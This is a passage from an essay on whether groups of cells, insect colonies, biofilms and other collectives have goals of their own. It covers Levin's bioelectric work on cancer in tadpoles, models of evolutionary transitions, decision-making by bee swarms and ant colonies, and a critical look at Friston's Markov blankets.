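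However, sharing in the program led neighbours to open a temporary tunnel, let the stressed cell through and stay where they were, rather than become restless and look for new positions as the hypothesis proposes. Cells in both moving populations also received long-range signals about where the embryo needed a cell of their colour. The comparison therefore mainly shows that cells get further when others let them pass.

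The simulation also doesn't explain where the collective goal comes from. The researchers supplied the finished face, and a cell was stressed if its colour didn't match the face at its position. Sharing stress helped the group reach this preset goal.

### How set points could grow

A single cell can keep its voltage steady with a feedback loop that opens or closes channels. According to Levin, gap junctions let connected cells carry out each step of this loop on a larger scale. The cells can measure conditions across a whole region, compare them with a pattern instead of a single value, and correct the difference by growing or changing shape. The group then has a larger cognitive light cone, meaning it can pursue larger goals than its members can.

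Joining two feedback loops does not by itself create a larger goal. If a wide-open junction connects a cell with a set point of −70 millivolts to a neighbour with a set point of −30, both may settle at about −50, which is only a compromise between their two small goals.

The sensitivity of junctions to voltage could let a tissue hold a pattern. If a junction closes when the cells on either side differ too much in voltage, cells within a region will stay at the same voltage while neighbouring regions drift apart. A network of this kind can have several stable patterns and can restore one of them from a part. Levin compares it to a Hopfield network, an artificial neural network that completes a stored picture from a fragment. Here the set point does belong to the group, because no single cell contains the pattern.

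He illustrates a goal on this scale with a transplanted salamander limb, which adjusts the number of fingers it grows to suit its new position. A lone cell, by contrast, might react only to the acidity around it. The limb shows that tissue can respond to its place in the body, but it doesn't show that a voltage pattern determines how many fingers it grows.

*The scaling of goals from cellular to anatomical homeostasis* describes a simulation that tries to bridge this gap. As in tissue with gap junctions, the cells receive signals with no record of where they came from. The reward depends on how well the whole collective performs, so the step from cell-sized to body-sized goals relied on something outside the cells that favoured success at the larger scale. In nature, selection among whole animals could do this.

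### Cancer as a smaller self

If connections between cells create a larger self, losing them should shrink it, and Levin thinks this is what happens in cancer. He thinks a cancer cell is as selfish as a healthy one but has a smaller self. The healthy cell's self includes the whole body, while the cancer cell's includes only the cell, which treats the rest of the body as surroundings to exploit. The cancer cell's goals also cover a shorter time, since a tumour may kill the body, and itself, within a year. If Levin is right, isolating cells should cause cancer and reconnecting them should suppress it.

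His laboratory has tested related ideas in frogs by injecting embryos with genetic instructions for a human oncogene, a gene that promotes cancer, such as mutant KRAS. Some of the tadpoles develop what the researchers call tumour-like structures, in which disorganised cells divide rapidly and attract blood vessels. These cells are also depolarised compared with their neighbours. From 2013, Brook Chernet and Levin reported that adding ion channels that hyperpolarise cells, making the inside more negative, made the growths less common.

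More surprisingly, the added channels worked even when they were far from the oncogene. Chernet and Levin (2014) found significantly fewer growths when they hyperpolarised distant parts of the tadpole (*Transmembrane voltage potential of somatic cells controls oncogene-mediated tumorigenesis at long-range*). *Use of genetically encoded, light-gated ion translocators to control tumorigenesis* extended the method to growths that had already formed, using light-sensitive channels and pumps to remove them.

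These experiments are good evidence that voltage influences tumour formation, but they don't show that it does so by restoring a larger self. *Xenopus Models of Cancer*, a review of research on frogs, summarises a proposed mechanism in which hyperpolarisation increases the tumour's uptake of butyrate, a small fatty acid. Butyrate blocks enzymes that help control gene activity, and the cells divide less. A drug could have the same effect without reconnecting the cells.

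*Long-range gap junctional signaling controls oncogene-mediated tumorigenesis in Xenopus laevis embryos* (Chernet, Fields and Levin, 2015) tested the idea more directly, and its results went against the simplest version. The researchers injected the oncogene with two dyes, one small enough to pass through gap junctions and one too large. In all five tadpoles they examined, the small dye had spread from the tumour into healthy tissue, so the tumour cells had not cut themselves off. The researchers then altered the gap junctions in different parts of the embryo. When they injected one side with the oncogene alone, 35% of embryos developed tumours.

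| Change to gap junctions | Change in share of embryos with tumours |
|---|---|
| Blocked on the oncogene's side | Down 6.6 percentage points |
| Blocked on both sides | Down 5.8 points |
| Blocked on the opposite side only | Down 15.8 points |
| Extra junctions on the opposite side or throughout | Up 6.4 to 11.4 points |
| Extra junctions on the oncogene's side only | No significant change |

Chernet and colleagues' results contradict the idea that cancer is just a loss of connection, which implies that blocking gap junctions should produce more tumours and adding them should produce fewer. Surprised by this, they suggested that the left and right sides of the embryo restrain each other's growth through alternating changes in voltage. In their model, cells with blocked junctions send a stronger restraining signal to the other side. They chose several of the model's values to fit the tumour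 rates, so its close agreement with those rates is weak support. But the model also predicted that blocking junctions would matter across the left-right axis and not between back and belly. When they tested this, tumour incidence was 20.5% in the left-right group and 32.4% in the back-belly group, compared with 35% in the controls. This makes it more likely that the pattern of connections matters, although "withdrawal to a smaller self" no longer describes what happens very well.

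Evidence from human cancer is similarly mixed. According to *Bioelectric Dysregulation in Cancer Initiation, Promotion, and Progression*, normal human breast cells have a resting voltage of about −60 millivolts, while breast cancer cells from patients are at about −13. But rapidly dividing cells tend to be depolarised anyway, so this difference could be a result of the cancer. Many human tumours make fewer connexins, the proteins that form gap junctions, and mice lacking one connexin had 25 times the usual rate of spontaneous liver tumours. But Chernet and colleagues point out that melanoma cells make more of a connexin when they leave the skin, apparently because it helps them connect to the lining of blood vessels and invade new sites.

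Tadpoles can also show only so much about human cancer. Their growths appear in a few days in an embryo, while most human cancers develop over years in adult tissue and accumulate mutations along the way. Embryonic tissue can also sometimes make cancer cells behave normally. Levin stresses that the tadpoles' pigment cells can convert with no genetic damage, which suggests that mutations are not always necessary in frogs. This doesn't show how often human cancers begin without genetic damage, or that correcting the voltage would cure a cancer that already has many mutations.

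### How evolution suppresses conflict

Evolutionary biologists explain cancer differently, as natural selection among the cells of one body. Cells that divide faster leave more descendants until the body dies. These biologists ask why this doesn't happen all the time, and they study the question as part of a wider subject, evolutionary transitions in individuality. The biologist Paul Rainey describes these transitions as cases where formerly independent entities become parts of a new unit and "share a reproductive fate".

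Relatedness provides much of the answer. In the 1960s the British biologist W. D. Hamilton showed that natural selection can favour a costly act if

*rb* > *c*

where *c* is the cost to the one who acts, *b* is the benefit to the recipient, and *r* is how closely they are related. The cells of an animal usually descend from one fertilised egg, so *r* is close to 1. A liver cell will never have offspring outside the body, but by keeping the body alive it helps copies of its genes in the eggs or sperm.

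Other features keep relatedness high and keep cells from gaining by cheating. Because each generation starts from a single cell, a selfish mutant cannot enter the next body alongside healthy cells and compete with them again. Many animals also set aside their germ line, the cells that will become eggs or sperm, early in development, so a mutation in the liver can harm the animal but cannot reach its offspring. Policing stops some of the remaining cheats. The immune system destroys some abnormal cells, and the orderly division of chromosomes when eggs and sperm form gives rival copies of a gene an equal chance of being passed on.

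Flatworms fit this account less neatly. Some planarians reproduce by splitting in two, with no single-cell stage, which lets genetic differences build up among their cells. Yet they regenerate reliably and rarely get cancer. In *Design for an Individual*, Watson, Levin and Buckley (2022) cite these worms as evidence that a body can act with unity of purpose without being genetically uniform. They also note that a colony of genetically identical bacteria is not usually considered one organism.

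A larger objection is that relatedness explains cooperation only once there is a pattern of who interacts with whom, and doesn't explain how that pattern arose. A separate germ line and development from a single cell look like adaptations of a whole animal, but before there were whole animals, selection could act only on cells. That leaves open why cells would evolve features that ended their own independence.

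One possible answer is ecological scaffolding, in which the surroundings temporarily hold cells in groups, as a body would. If microbes form mats around separate reed stems, for example, some mats will survive and colonise new stems while others die out. Selection among mats can then favour microbes that cooperate and, eventually, microbes that hold the group together without the reeds. *Biological arrow of time* (2024) interprets this as creating a loop in which the group controls how resources spread and the cells' division of labour sustains the group. Watson, Levin and Buckley object that scaffolding depends on finding suitable conditions by luck.

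### Individuals as learning networks

Their alternative compares the formation of an individual with learning in a neural network. Watson, Mills and colleagues (2015) had developed this idea for evolution more generally in *Evolutionary Connectionism*. The alternative starts with the question of when a group has an effect that its members do not already explain.

In a model of two cells with characters *z*₁ and *z*₂, 1 means a cell specialises in reproduction and 0 means it specialises in feeding. Ω is the group's reproductive output, and each cell's own fitness, *ω*, rises and falls with Ω. The table gives three ways Ω could depend on the cells.

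| *z*₁ | *z*₂ | Ω if contributions add up | Ω if both must be 1 | Ω if the cells must differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

When contributions add up, changing *z*₁ from 0 to 1 always raises *ω*₁, so we can predict the direction of selection without mentioning the group. When both cells must be 1, the change sometimes has no effect but never lowers *ω*₁. In the last column, which shows the exclusive or (XOR) function, the change raises *ω*₁ if *z*₂ is 0 and lowers it if *z*₂ is 1. Neither value of *z*₁ is better in itself, because *ω*₁ depends on whether the two cells differ.

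This creates a problem for reproduction. If the group starts from a single cell and its descendants are all alike, Ω is 0. If it starts from two different kinds of cell, the kind that divides faster may take over. Watson, Levin and Buckley propose that the cells inherit the same flexible rule, *z*₁ = 1 − *z*₂, or "become whatever your neighbour is not". Cells with the same genes can then do different jobs. Selection can consistently favour this rule, but not either job. In 2016 Tudge and colleagues showed that such a rule can evolve in simulated pairs of genetically identical cells.

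XOR is also a famous problem in machine learning. A single artificial neuron that adds up its weighted inputs cannot compute it, but a network with an intermediate layer can. One unit in that layer detects "*z*₁ without *z*₂", another detects "*z*₂ without *z*₁", and the output is 1 if either is active. A network can also learn relationships without a supervisor. In Hebbian learning, a standard method, each connection changes by

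Δ*w*ᵢⱼ = *η* *s*ᵢ*s*ⱼ

where *s*ᵢ and *s*ⱼ are the states of two units, each +1 or −1, *w*ᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection between them, and *η* is the learning rate. If the units are in the same state, their connection becomes more positive, which makes them more likely to agree in future. The network has learned "these two match", so it can complete both the pattern +1, +1 that it has seen and the pattern −1, −1 that it has not.

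In the evolutionary version, the states are the cells' traits and the connections are how cells influence one another. Watson, Levin and Buckley propose that selection on the cells can gradually organise these connections, much as Hebbian learning does, and that a new level of individual corresponds to an added layer in the network.

This remains a hypothesis. Tudge and colleagues simulated only two cells and assumed they were genetically identical, which is one of the things a theory of transitions has to explain. Watson, Levin and Buckley acknowledge that nobody has shown the same result for larger networks when selection acts only on the parts. XOR relationships are also too common to be enough to identify an individual. For example, two drivers who meet at a narrow bridge do best if one goes and the other waits, but they remain separate organisms. The model is more useful for showing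 when selection on a group can change which traits win than for showing that the group has goals.

### Do the two accounts compete?

Gap junctions and shared stress may explain how cells coordinate while an animal is alive. Relatedness, development from a single cell and policing mostly answer a different question, which is why lineages of cooperating cells lasted instead of breaking up into competitors. In 2019 Levin described his own view as complementary to evolutionary ones, and I think he is right. Biologists similarly explain birdsong both by the muscles and nerves that produce it and by its success in attracting mates.

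The accounts conflict over some claims. If coupling alone made cheating impossible, bodies would have little need for policing, but the tadpole tumours grew while still connected to healthy tissue. The accounts could also lead to different cancer treatments. If a tumour persists because its cells have lost coordination, restoring the right signals should lastingly return them to normal. If it persists because of selection among mutant cells, some cells may evolve to ignore the signals, and the tumour should return. Following treated tumours for long enough, and sequencing any that came back, would help show which process matters more.

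Neither account settles whether a well-coordinated group is an agent. In *Agency in the Evolutionary Transition to Multicellularity*, Newman, Benítez and colleagues treat the binding of cells as a prerequisite for a new kind of individual, but not as what defines it. They think such an individual might arise gradually, as selection starts to act on the group, or quite abruptly, when cells that stick together become a new form of matter. For instance, a mass of cells can behave somewhat like a liquid and take on shapes and properties that no separate cell has.

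Newman and colleagues also require more of an agent than Levin does. Among other things, they expect it to maintain a boundary, repair itself, explore its surroundings and act in idiosyncratic ways that may not help it survive. They count a slime mould's progress through a maze as agency because it involves something like a choice. They don't count the formation of segments in a bird embryo because it is automatic, though useful. Some embryonic cells sort themselves into layers because they stick to one another with different strengths. Newman and colleagues compare this to a ball rolling down a slope.

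By this standard, much of the development that Levin treats as goal-directed would not show agency, even if gap junctions bound the cells together perfectly. But the standard is hard to apply, because an experimenter who sees an organism respond in two ways to the same situation has to show that it chose between them, rather than responding differently by chance or because of an unmeasured condition. Newman and colleagues consider animal embryos a poor place to look for agency because animals have been evolving as multicellular organisms for more than 600 million years. They prefer social bacteria and amoebae, whose cells live separately for part of their lives and then come together, so researchers can compare what the cells do alone with what they do as a group.

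## Insect colonies and microbial groups as decision makers

The cells of a flatworm touch one another and share ions through gap junctions, so people naturally think of them as one body. The bees in a swarm have no such connections. They can be kilometres apart, and each has her own brain, stomach and senses. If a swarm can still have a goal of its own, then signals between separate animals can be enough to make them a larger agent.

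### How a honeybee swarm chooses a home

In spring, several thousand worker honeybees leave their hive with their mother queen and hang in a cluster nearby for a few days. Several hundred of the oldest bees act as scouts and look for a cavity to nest in, such as a hollow tree. A scout that finds one returns and performs a waggle dance. The angle and length of each waggle indicate the direction and distance of the site, and she tends to keep dancing longer for a better site. Other scouts follow the dance, inspect the site and may then dance for it themselves, so support for a good site grows faster than support for a poor one. When the number of scouts at one site reaches a threshold, called a quorum, they start making a piping sound. This prompts the rest of the swarm to warm up for flight, and the whole swarm then leaves for the new home.

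Recruitment alone could leave a swarm split between two good sites. In *Stop Signals Provide Cross Inhibition in Collective Decision-Making by Honeybee Swarms*, Seeley and five colleagues (2011) investigated how swarms avoid this. Biologists already knew that a forager that has met danger at a food source butts her head against nestmates dancing for it, giving each a brief vibration called a stop signal. The researchers found that scouts also give stop signals to other scouts that are dancing. They filmed 40 dancing scouts, 23 of which received a total of 109 stop signals. Dancers usually ignored a single signal but stopped dancing after several, on average 36 seconds after the first.

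The researchers then took two swarms, one at a time, to an island with no natural nest cavities and offered each two identical boxes. They painted visitors to one box pink and visitors to the other yellow. While the swarms were choosing, dancers received 213 stop signals from scouts of the other box and 24 from scouts of their own. Once the piping began, this bias disappeared (185 against 210). The swarm had chosen by then, and silencing every dancer helps to keep the scouts on the cluster, ready to fly. Before the piping, 66% of dancers in these swarms received stop signals, compared with 26% in two other swarms that were offered only one box.

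The evidence that stop signals end dances is good but indirect. Even in long dances, the signals came mostly in the last few circuits, which we would not expect if bees simply received more of them as time went on. But the researchers only watched the bees and did not test the effect by delivering stop signals themselves.

### How stop signals break a tie

It isn't obvious how stop signals could settle a choice between equal sites, because two equally matched groups of scouts silence each other at the same rate. A model that Pais, Hogan and colleagues (2013), in *A Mechanism for Value-Sensitive Decision-Making*, analysed shows how it works. Let *A* and *B* be the shares of scouts committed to each site, *U* the share committed to neither, *v* the quality of both sites, and *σ* the strength of stop signalling. Then

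d*A*/d*t* = *vU* − *A*/*v* + *vUA* − *σAB*

The four terms represent scouts that discover the site, scouts that lose interest in it, scouts that join because of a dance, and scouts that the other side silences. The equation for *B* is the same with *A* and *B* exchanged. Subtracting one from the other gives

d(*A* − *B*)/d*t* = (*vU* − 1/*v*)(*A* − *B*)

The stop signals cancel out, but a small lead for either site still grows if *U*, the uncommitted share of scouts, is greater than 1/*v*², because the side with more dancers recruits more of the uncommitted scouts. Stop signals help by returning scouts to the uncommitted pool. If *v* is 2, a lead grows only while more than a quarter of the scouts are uncommitted. Without stop signals, the uncommitted share settles at about 8%, and the swarm stays split. The tie breaks when *σ* exceeds 4*v*³/(*v*² − 1)², about 3.6 in this case, and chance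 decides which site wins.

If *v* is 3, the threshold falls to about 1.7, so a tie between good sites breaks more easily than a tie between poor ones. Pais and colleagues point out that this could be useful, because a swarm deadlocked over two poor sites still has uncommitted scouts who may find a better one. In their simulations, the swarm chooses the better site when one appears. If none appears, stronger stop signalling would let the swarm settle for a poor site before its stored honey runs out. The island experiment did not test these model predictions because its boxes were identical.

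Neuroscientists use similar models for decisions in the brains of monkeys and people. In one, populations of neurons gather noisy evidence for different options and inhibit one another until one population reaches a threshold. In Live Science's *Head Butts & Waggle Dances*, the biologist Iain Couzin, who did not take part in the bee study, said it showed that a fundamental process in human decision making is similarly important for bees. The two systems do choose in similar ways, but this is little evidence that a swarm has a mind, because Pais and colleagues suggest that the same model may also describe regulatory circuits inside a single cell.

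### Ant colonies, decoys and mistakes

*Temnothorax* ants live in small colonies in hollow acorns and rock crevices and often have to move. According to *Information Certainty Determines Social and Private Information Use in Ants*, a scout that finds a suitable site leads nestmates there one at a time, and recruits faster to a better site. Once enough ants are inside, the scouts switch to carrying the rest of the colony, which is quicker than leading them. The colony can therefore choose the better of two sites even if most of its ants have seen only one.

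Insect colonies may avoid a mistake that animals often make when they compare options. Suppose a shopper cannot decide between a cheap camera and a good one, then sees a third that costs as much as the good one but takes worse pictures. Nobody would buy this third camera, but it can act as a decoy that makes the good one look more attractive. Scientific American's *Mindless Collectives Better at Rational Decision-Making Than Brainy Individuals* describes a similar test with 26 ant colonies, which split about equally between two nests. Ants dislike bright nests, so the decoy was a nest that resembled one of the two but was brighter inside. Adding it did not change the split.

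In *Emergence of group rationality from irrational individuals*, Sasaki and Pratt (2011) found that single ants switched their preference between two nests depending on which decoy they had experienced, while colonies' preferences stayed the same. This is probably because few ants in a colony make the comparison that misleads a lone ant. According to *How collective comparisons emerge without individual comparisons of the options*, a model can reproduce colonies' choices even if each ant accepts or rejects a nest without comparing it with another. *Nest attributes influence choice accuracy, but not decision latency in acorn ants* reports that a single ant takes longer to move when the two nests are similar, but a colony takes less time. Comparing single ants with colonies is a little unfair, though, because a worker would not normally move to a new nest alone.

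Colonies also make errors of their own. Sasaki, Granovskiy and colleagues (2013), in *Ant colonies outperform individuals when a sensory discrimination task is difficult*, tested how well ants chose between nests with different light levels. Colonies did better than single ants when the levels were close, but worse when the difference was obvious. Positive feedback probably explains why they did worse, because a few early recruits to the wrong nest can draw others after them. Nicolis, Zabzina and colleagues (2011), in *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback*, showed mathematically that the best strength of feedback depends on the number of options. A group whose feedback suits two options may therefore change its preference when a third appears, so groups can be inconsistent even though the ants resisted decoys.

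Some apparent errors are harder to judge. In *Ant Colonies Prefer Infected over Uninfected Nest Sites*, 26 of 31 pharaoh ant colonies moved into a nest containing dead ants covered in a lethal fungus rather than one with uninfected corpses. This put them at risk of infection, but a little exposure might help to immunise the colony. The colonies also showed no significant preference between an infected nest and an empty one.

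Ant colonies made a clearer mistake in an experiment by the biologist Deborah Gordon. PBS's *How Ants Respond to Predators Suggests Superorganism Capabilities* explains that in some species, ants in the nest stop going out if no returning scouts bump into them, which protects the colony from a predator waiting outside. Gordon removed the scouts but dropped small glass beads into the entrance, and the colonies kept sending ants out. The colony responds to the rate of contact at the entrance, which is normally a good guide to whether it is safe outside.

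### Electrical signals in a biofilm

Bacteria often live in biofilms, dense communities attached to a surface. In a biofilm of *Bacillus subtilis*, cells at the edge get first access to glutamate, a nutrient, and can starve the cells inside. But the biofilm periodically stops growing, which lets more glutamate reach the interior. Prindle, Liu and colleagues found that waves of potassium coordinate these pauses (*Ion channels enable electrical communication within bacterial communities*, 2015).

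A wave starts when starved cells in the interior open a potassium channel called YugO and release potassium. The potassium depolarises neighbouring cells, which makes it harder for them to take up glutamate. They then run short too, open their own channels and pass the signal on. Because every cell renews the signal, the wave travels at a steady speed without fading. When it reaches the edge, the cells there take up less glutamate and leave more for the interior.

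Several experiments support this account. When Prindle and colleagues withheld glutamate, normal bacteria released potassium but bacteria without the *yugO* gene did not. In biofilms whose channels lacked the part that controls their opening, the signal weakened on its way to the edge. The oscillations stopped when the researchers raised the potassium outside the cells to the level inside. It is less certain that the interior gets extra food, because the researchers inferred this from the known link between a cell's voltage and its uptake of glutamate.

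Rorot (2026), in *Looking for keys in model organisms*, raises the more general concern that researchers in this area partly reason backwards from brains to bacteria. Ion channels carry signals over long distances in nerves, so the researchers looked for the same function in a biofilm. It would be circular to treat the resemblance as independent evidence about how brains work. Rorot accepts that the experiments aim to provide separate evidence for the signalling, but he warns against treating the signalling as separate from metabolism, because the two are closely linked in a biofilm.

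The potassium travels through the fluid around the cells, so it can also affect cells outside the group. *Physical communication pathways in bacteria* describes waves from *B. subtilis* biofilms that reach cells of another species, *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. A cell can therefore receive a group's signals without being part of the group.

### A variable that only the group regulates

These cases suggest a test for whether a goal belongs to a group. The group should restore some variable after a disturbance, even though no member senses that variable or pursues a target for it. A burning theatre, for example, empties because each person wants to get out, so there is no need to credit the crowd with a goal.

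In the biofilm, the variable would be the balance of food between the interior and the edge. No cell can sense this balance, but when the interior starves, the biofilm restores it. However, Prindle and colleagues suggest that opening YugO may also help a cell take up glutamate or retain ammonium. If so, each cell could be opening YugO for its own benefit, with the better balance as a side effect.

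For the swarm, the variable would be agreement on one site. A scout can detect how many bees are at a site, but she does not need to know how the whole swarm is divided, and while the swarm is choosing she promotes her own site even if it is losing. In the model with strong stop signalling, agreement is also stable, so a swarm that lost a few supporters of the leading site would return to agreement. An experimenter could test this by removing some of the leading site's scouts halfway through the decision and checking whether the swarm still agrees on one site.

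Gal and Kronauer (2022), in *The emergence of a collective sensory response threshold in ant colonies*, report a variable that clearly belongs to the group, the temperature at which a colony evacuates its nest. When they warmed the floor beneath clonal raider ants, colonies of 36 tended to leave at about 34 °C and larger colonies at higher temperatures. If the ants were pooling their estimates of the temperature, colony size should not affect the threshold. If one alarmed ant could set off the rest, larger colonies should leave at lower temperatures. Gal and Kronauer's model instead explains the threshold by a balance between ants exciting their neighbours and the colony as a whole restraining them, so no ant has to count the others. But having a threshold does not show that a colony has a goal, since a fuse also has a threshold. The ants gathered into a nest again after the floor cooled,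 but each may simply have settled beside the larvae and other ants.

The same problem arises with a flock of birds or a school of fish. Computer simulations produce realistic flocks by having each bird follow three rules: stay near its neighbours, avoid hitting them and match their direction. A flock scattered by a falcon soon regroups, but each bird's attraction to its neighbours can explain this. The flock still passes the test if we apply it literally, because no bird senses how spread out the whole flock is.

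A stricter test is to disturb the group while leaving its members' goals satisfied. If a flock splits into two large halves that lose sight of each other, every bird still has neighbours at the right distance, so the three rules give the halves no reason to reunite. By contrast, Doering and Pratt, in *Symmetry breaking and pivotal individuals during the reunification of ant colonies*, found that divided colonies of the ant *Temnothorax rugatulus* reunited even when the two nests were identical, so neither half could get a better nest by moving. This is stronger evidence of a group goal than coordinated movement is, but it isn't conclusive, because some ants may visit both nests, notice nestmates in each and try to bring them together.

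### Does a group need shared reproductive interests?

Some biologists reserve the word "superorganism" for colonies whose members depend on one another to reproduce. James Marshall, who co-wrote the bee study, told Inside Science that individuals in a superorganism have the same interests as the group. Most worker bees leave no offspring and pass on their genes mainly through relatives, much as a liver cell does. The workers' interests still differ slightly because a queen mates with several males, but colonies have ways of suppressing the resulting conflict.

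The entomologist Thomas O'Shea-Wheller puts more emphasis on coordination. When he removed scouts outside a *Temnothorax albipennis* nest, the colony stopped sending out more, but when he poked a paintbrush into the nest, the colony fled. He told PBS that different coordinated responses like these help make the colony a superorganism, unlike a herd of wildebeest. Takao Sasaki, who ran the decoy experiments, was not convinced. He thought starlings might also respond differently to losses at the edge and the centre of a flock, but he would not call the flock a superorganism because birds act selfishly, whereas ants take risks for the colony.

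Animals without shared reproductive interests can still make good decisions together. In 2013 Andrew Berdahl and colleagues reported that larger schools of golden shiners, small fish that prefer shade, were better at finding dark areas. Each fish slowed down where it was darker and followed its neighbours, which turned the school toward the shade even if no fish could tell which way the light was fading. But this doesn't show that a school has a goal of its own, because every fish prefers the dark.

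A market is a better counterexample. If bread runs short, its price rises, bakers make more, and the shortage ends. The market thus regulates the balance between supply and demand, although its members are strangers with competing interests and none of them is trying to do so. In the cybernetic sense, it has a goal. Anyone who accepts this but denies that a market is an agent must therefore require more for agency than group-level regulation. One candidate is shared reproductive interests, but requiring them would also exclude any group of machines that does not reproduce, however well it pursued a common goal.

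## Agents within agents in the free-energy account

To test whether a swarm or a market has a goal, an experimenter must first decide what belongs to it. The neuroscientist Karl Friston proposed a general way to decide in *Life as we know it* (2013). He argued that a statistical boundary called a Markov blanket separates a persisting thing from its surroundings, and that the inside will appear to infer what is outside and act on it. This free-energy account is the main attempt to describe agents at every scale, from cells to animals to groups, with the same mathematics.

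### What a Markov blanket is

A Markov blanket is a set of variables which, once known, makes a system's inside statistically independent of its outside. In symbols,

*p*(inside, outside | blanket) = *p*(inside | blanket) × *p*(outside | blanket)

where the bar means "given". If we know the state of the blanket, learning about the outside doesn't improve our guess about the inside.

Imagine a simple bacterium that has plentiful food around it half the time. A receptor on its surface is on 90% of the time when food is plentiful and 10% of the time when it is scarce. An enzyme inside matches the receptor's state 90% of the time. If we know only that food is plentiful, the chance that the enzyme is on is 82% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), up from 50%, so the inside and the outside are correlated. But if we know that the receptor is on, the chance is 90% whether food is plentiful or not, which makes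 the receptor the blanket.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced Markov blankets in 1988 for networks in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly affects the second. A variable's blanket consists of its parents (the variables with arrows into it), its children (the variables it has arrows to) and its children's other parents. *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a burglar alarm. A burglar or a cat can cause movement in a house, and either movement or a power surge can set off the alarm. Two neighbours, Gloria and John, phone the owner if they hear it, but John has tinnitus and sometimes phones when there is no alarm.

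| Variable | Parents | Children | Children's other parents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movement | Burglar, cat | Alarm | Power surge |
| Alarm | Movement, power surge | Gloria's call, John's call | John's tinnitus |
| John's call | Alarm, John's tinnitus | None | None |

The power surge belongs to the blanket of movement even though neither causes the other. If the alarm is ringing, learning that there was no surge makes movement more likely.

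Friston divides the blanket into sensory states, which the outside affects directly, and active states, which it does not. The outside influences the inside through the sensory states, and the inside influences the outside through the active states. In a bacterium, the receptors would roughly correspond to sensory states and the flagella to active states.

### What minimising free energy means

Free energy here is a quantity from statistics, not the energy that drives an engine. It is the sum of two parts:

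free energy = surprise + error in the system's estimate of the outside

The surprise of a state is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability of finding that kind of system in that state. A state with probability 0.9 has a surprise of about 0.1, and one with probability 0.01 has a surprise of about 4.6. The error measures how far the estimate encoded in the system's internal states is from the best estimate anyone could make from the blanket. Because the error cannot be negative, a system with low free energy also has low surprise.

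A sleeper whose duvet has slipped off can reduce free energy in two ways. She can work out why she is cold, which reduces prediction error, and this is how the theory explains perception. She can also pull the duvet back, which reduces surprise by making her warm again, a more probable state for a human body. In this account, a set point is a state that is probable under the system's model, and pursuing a goal means making that prediction come true.

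In 2015 Friston and Levin, with two colleagues, applied this to body shape. Each simulated cell carried the same model of a finished body, and it moved and changed its signals until they fitted a place in that body. As with the smiling face in the stress-sharing simulation, the researchers supplied the target.

If goals are predictions, a creature that only wanted to avoid surprise could sit in a dark room forever. Friston, Ramstead and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles*, answer that agents minimise the free energy they expect in the future, which includes uncertainty, so they have a reason to switch on the light. This deals with the dark room, but what is usual for a creature can still differ from what is good for it. For example, someone who has been in pain for years still wants it to stop. A defender can say that the person's model never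 came to treat pain as probable, but then the model's probabilities reflect what the person wants, and the theory has not explained wanting in terms of prediction.

The theory also claims less about mechanism than its language suggests. Friston argued in 2013 that any system with a blanket will "appear to" minimise free energy if the share of time it spends in each of its states is stable over the long run. Such a system need not calculate free energy or contain a loop that compares a reading with a target.

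He illustrated the argument with a simulated "primordial soup" of 128 particles that interacted only at short range. Once the soup settled, he chose the eight most interconnected particles as the inside and worked out their blanket, which surrounded them much as a membrane surrounds a cell. The chemical states of the eight predicted the movements of five of the 82 particles outside the blanket better than they predicted any movements in a control that reversed the outside movements in time. When he stopped the internal, sensory or active particles from chemically influencing their neighbours, the cluster broke up.

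The break-up is the most interesting result, because it shows that the cluster's structure depended on exchanges among its parts. But Friston compared the damaged clusters only with an undamaged one, so the result doesn't show that damaging the blanket was more disruptive than damaging a similar number of particles elsewhere would have been. Bruineberg and colleagues add that a surrounding layer is unsurprising when only neighbours interact, and that choosing more or fewer than eight internal particles would have moved the boundary.

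### Blankets inside blankets

Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues (2018), in *The Markov blankets of life*, argue that living things are made of blankets within blankets. An organelle, a working part inside a cell, has a blanket. Organelles and their blankets make up the inside of a cell, which has its own blanket, and the pattern repeats through organs and animals to social groups. The state of the whole changes slowly and constrains its faster parts. Kirchhoff and colleagues think it is meaningful to speak of a larger blanket only when the whole constrains its parts in this way. They acknowledge that they describe this nesting but do not show that it arises by itself.

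These boundaries need not follow the skin. The water boatman, an aquatic insect, breathes underwater from air bubbles trapped in the hairs on its abdomen, and Kirchhoff and colleagues count the bubbles as part of its blanket. A group can also have a blanket without its members touching. In a honeybee swarm, the scouts could form a blanket, since the bees in the cluster learn about nest sites only through them.

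But a crowd in a theatre might also learn about the street only through the people near the door. It would then have the same statistical structure as the swarm but no goal of its own. Nested blankets therefore let the scale-free view describe different levels in the same terms, but they don't distinguish a collective agent from an aggregate.

Kirchhoff and colleagues accept a similar point about two pendulum clocks hanging from the same beam, which can fall into step because each slightly moves the beam. The beam is a blanket between them, so by the theory's definitions each pendulum infers the state of the other. Kirchhoff and colleagues call this "mere active inference" and reserve autonomy for systems capable of "adaptive active inference", which choose among actions by modelling their future consequences. This excludes the clocks, but it makes the model of the future, rather than the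 blanket, the mark of an agent. The requirement may also be too strict for the scale-free view, since nothing in the known machinery of *E. coli*, for example, clearly compares the results of possible future actions.

### The dispute over blankets

Friston himself raised the main difficulty in 2013, when he wrote that the universe probably contains an uncountable number of Markov blankets. He suggested that the blankets of living things might have unusually low entropy, meaning their states vary little. He then pointed out that a stone also has low entropy, whereas living things keep moving through a limited range of states. That is a reasonable description of life, but having a blanket doesn't imply it.

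Bruineberg and colleagues argue that the literature confuses a feature of a model with a boundary in the world. They compare Pearl's blankets to the contour lines on a map, which help people use the map but are not on the ground. Friston's blankets are supposed to be more like the mountains and rivers. So the usefulness of blankets in statistics is not evidence that they mark the edges of real agents.

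Their example is the knee-jerk reflex. A doctor's hammer or a command from the patient's brain can activate nerve cells in the spine that make the leg kick. The command and the hammer are both parents of the same child, the activity of those nerve cells, so the hammer belongs to the blanket of the command, just as the power surge belongs to the blanket of movement. Yet the hammer is clearly not part of the patient. A modeller can fix this by adding the nerve that runs from the knee to the spine, which then takes the hammer's place in the blanket. But this means the boundary depends on how much detail the modeller includes, and she added the nerve because she already knew where the patient ended.

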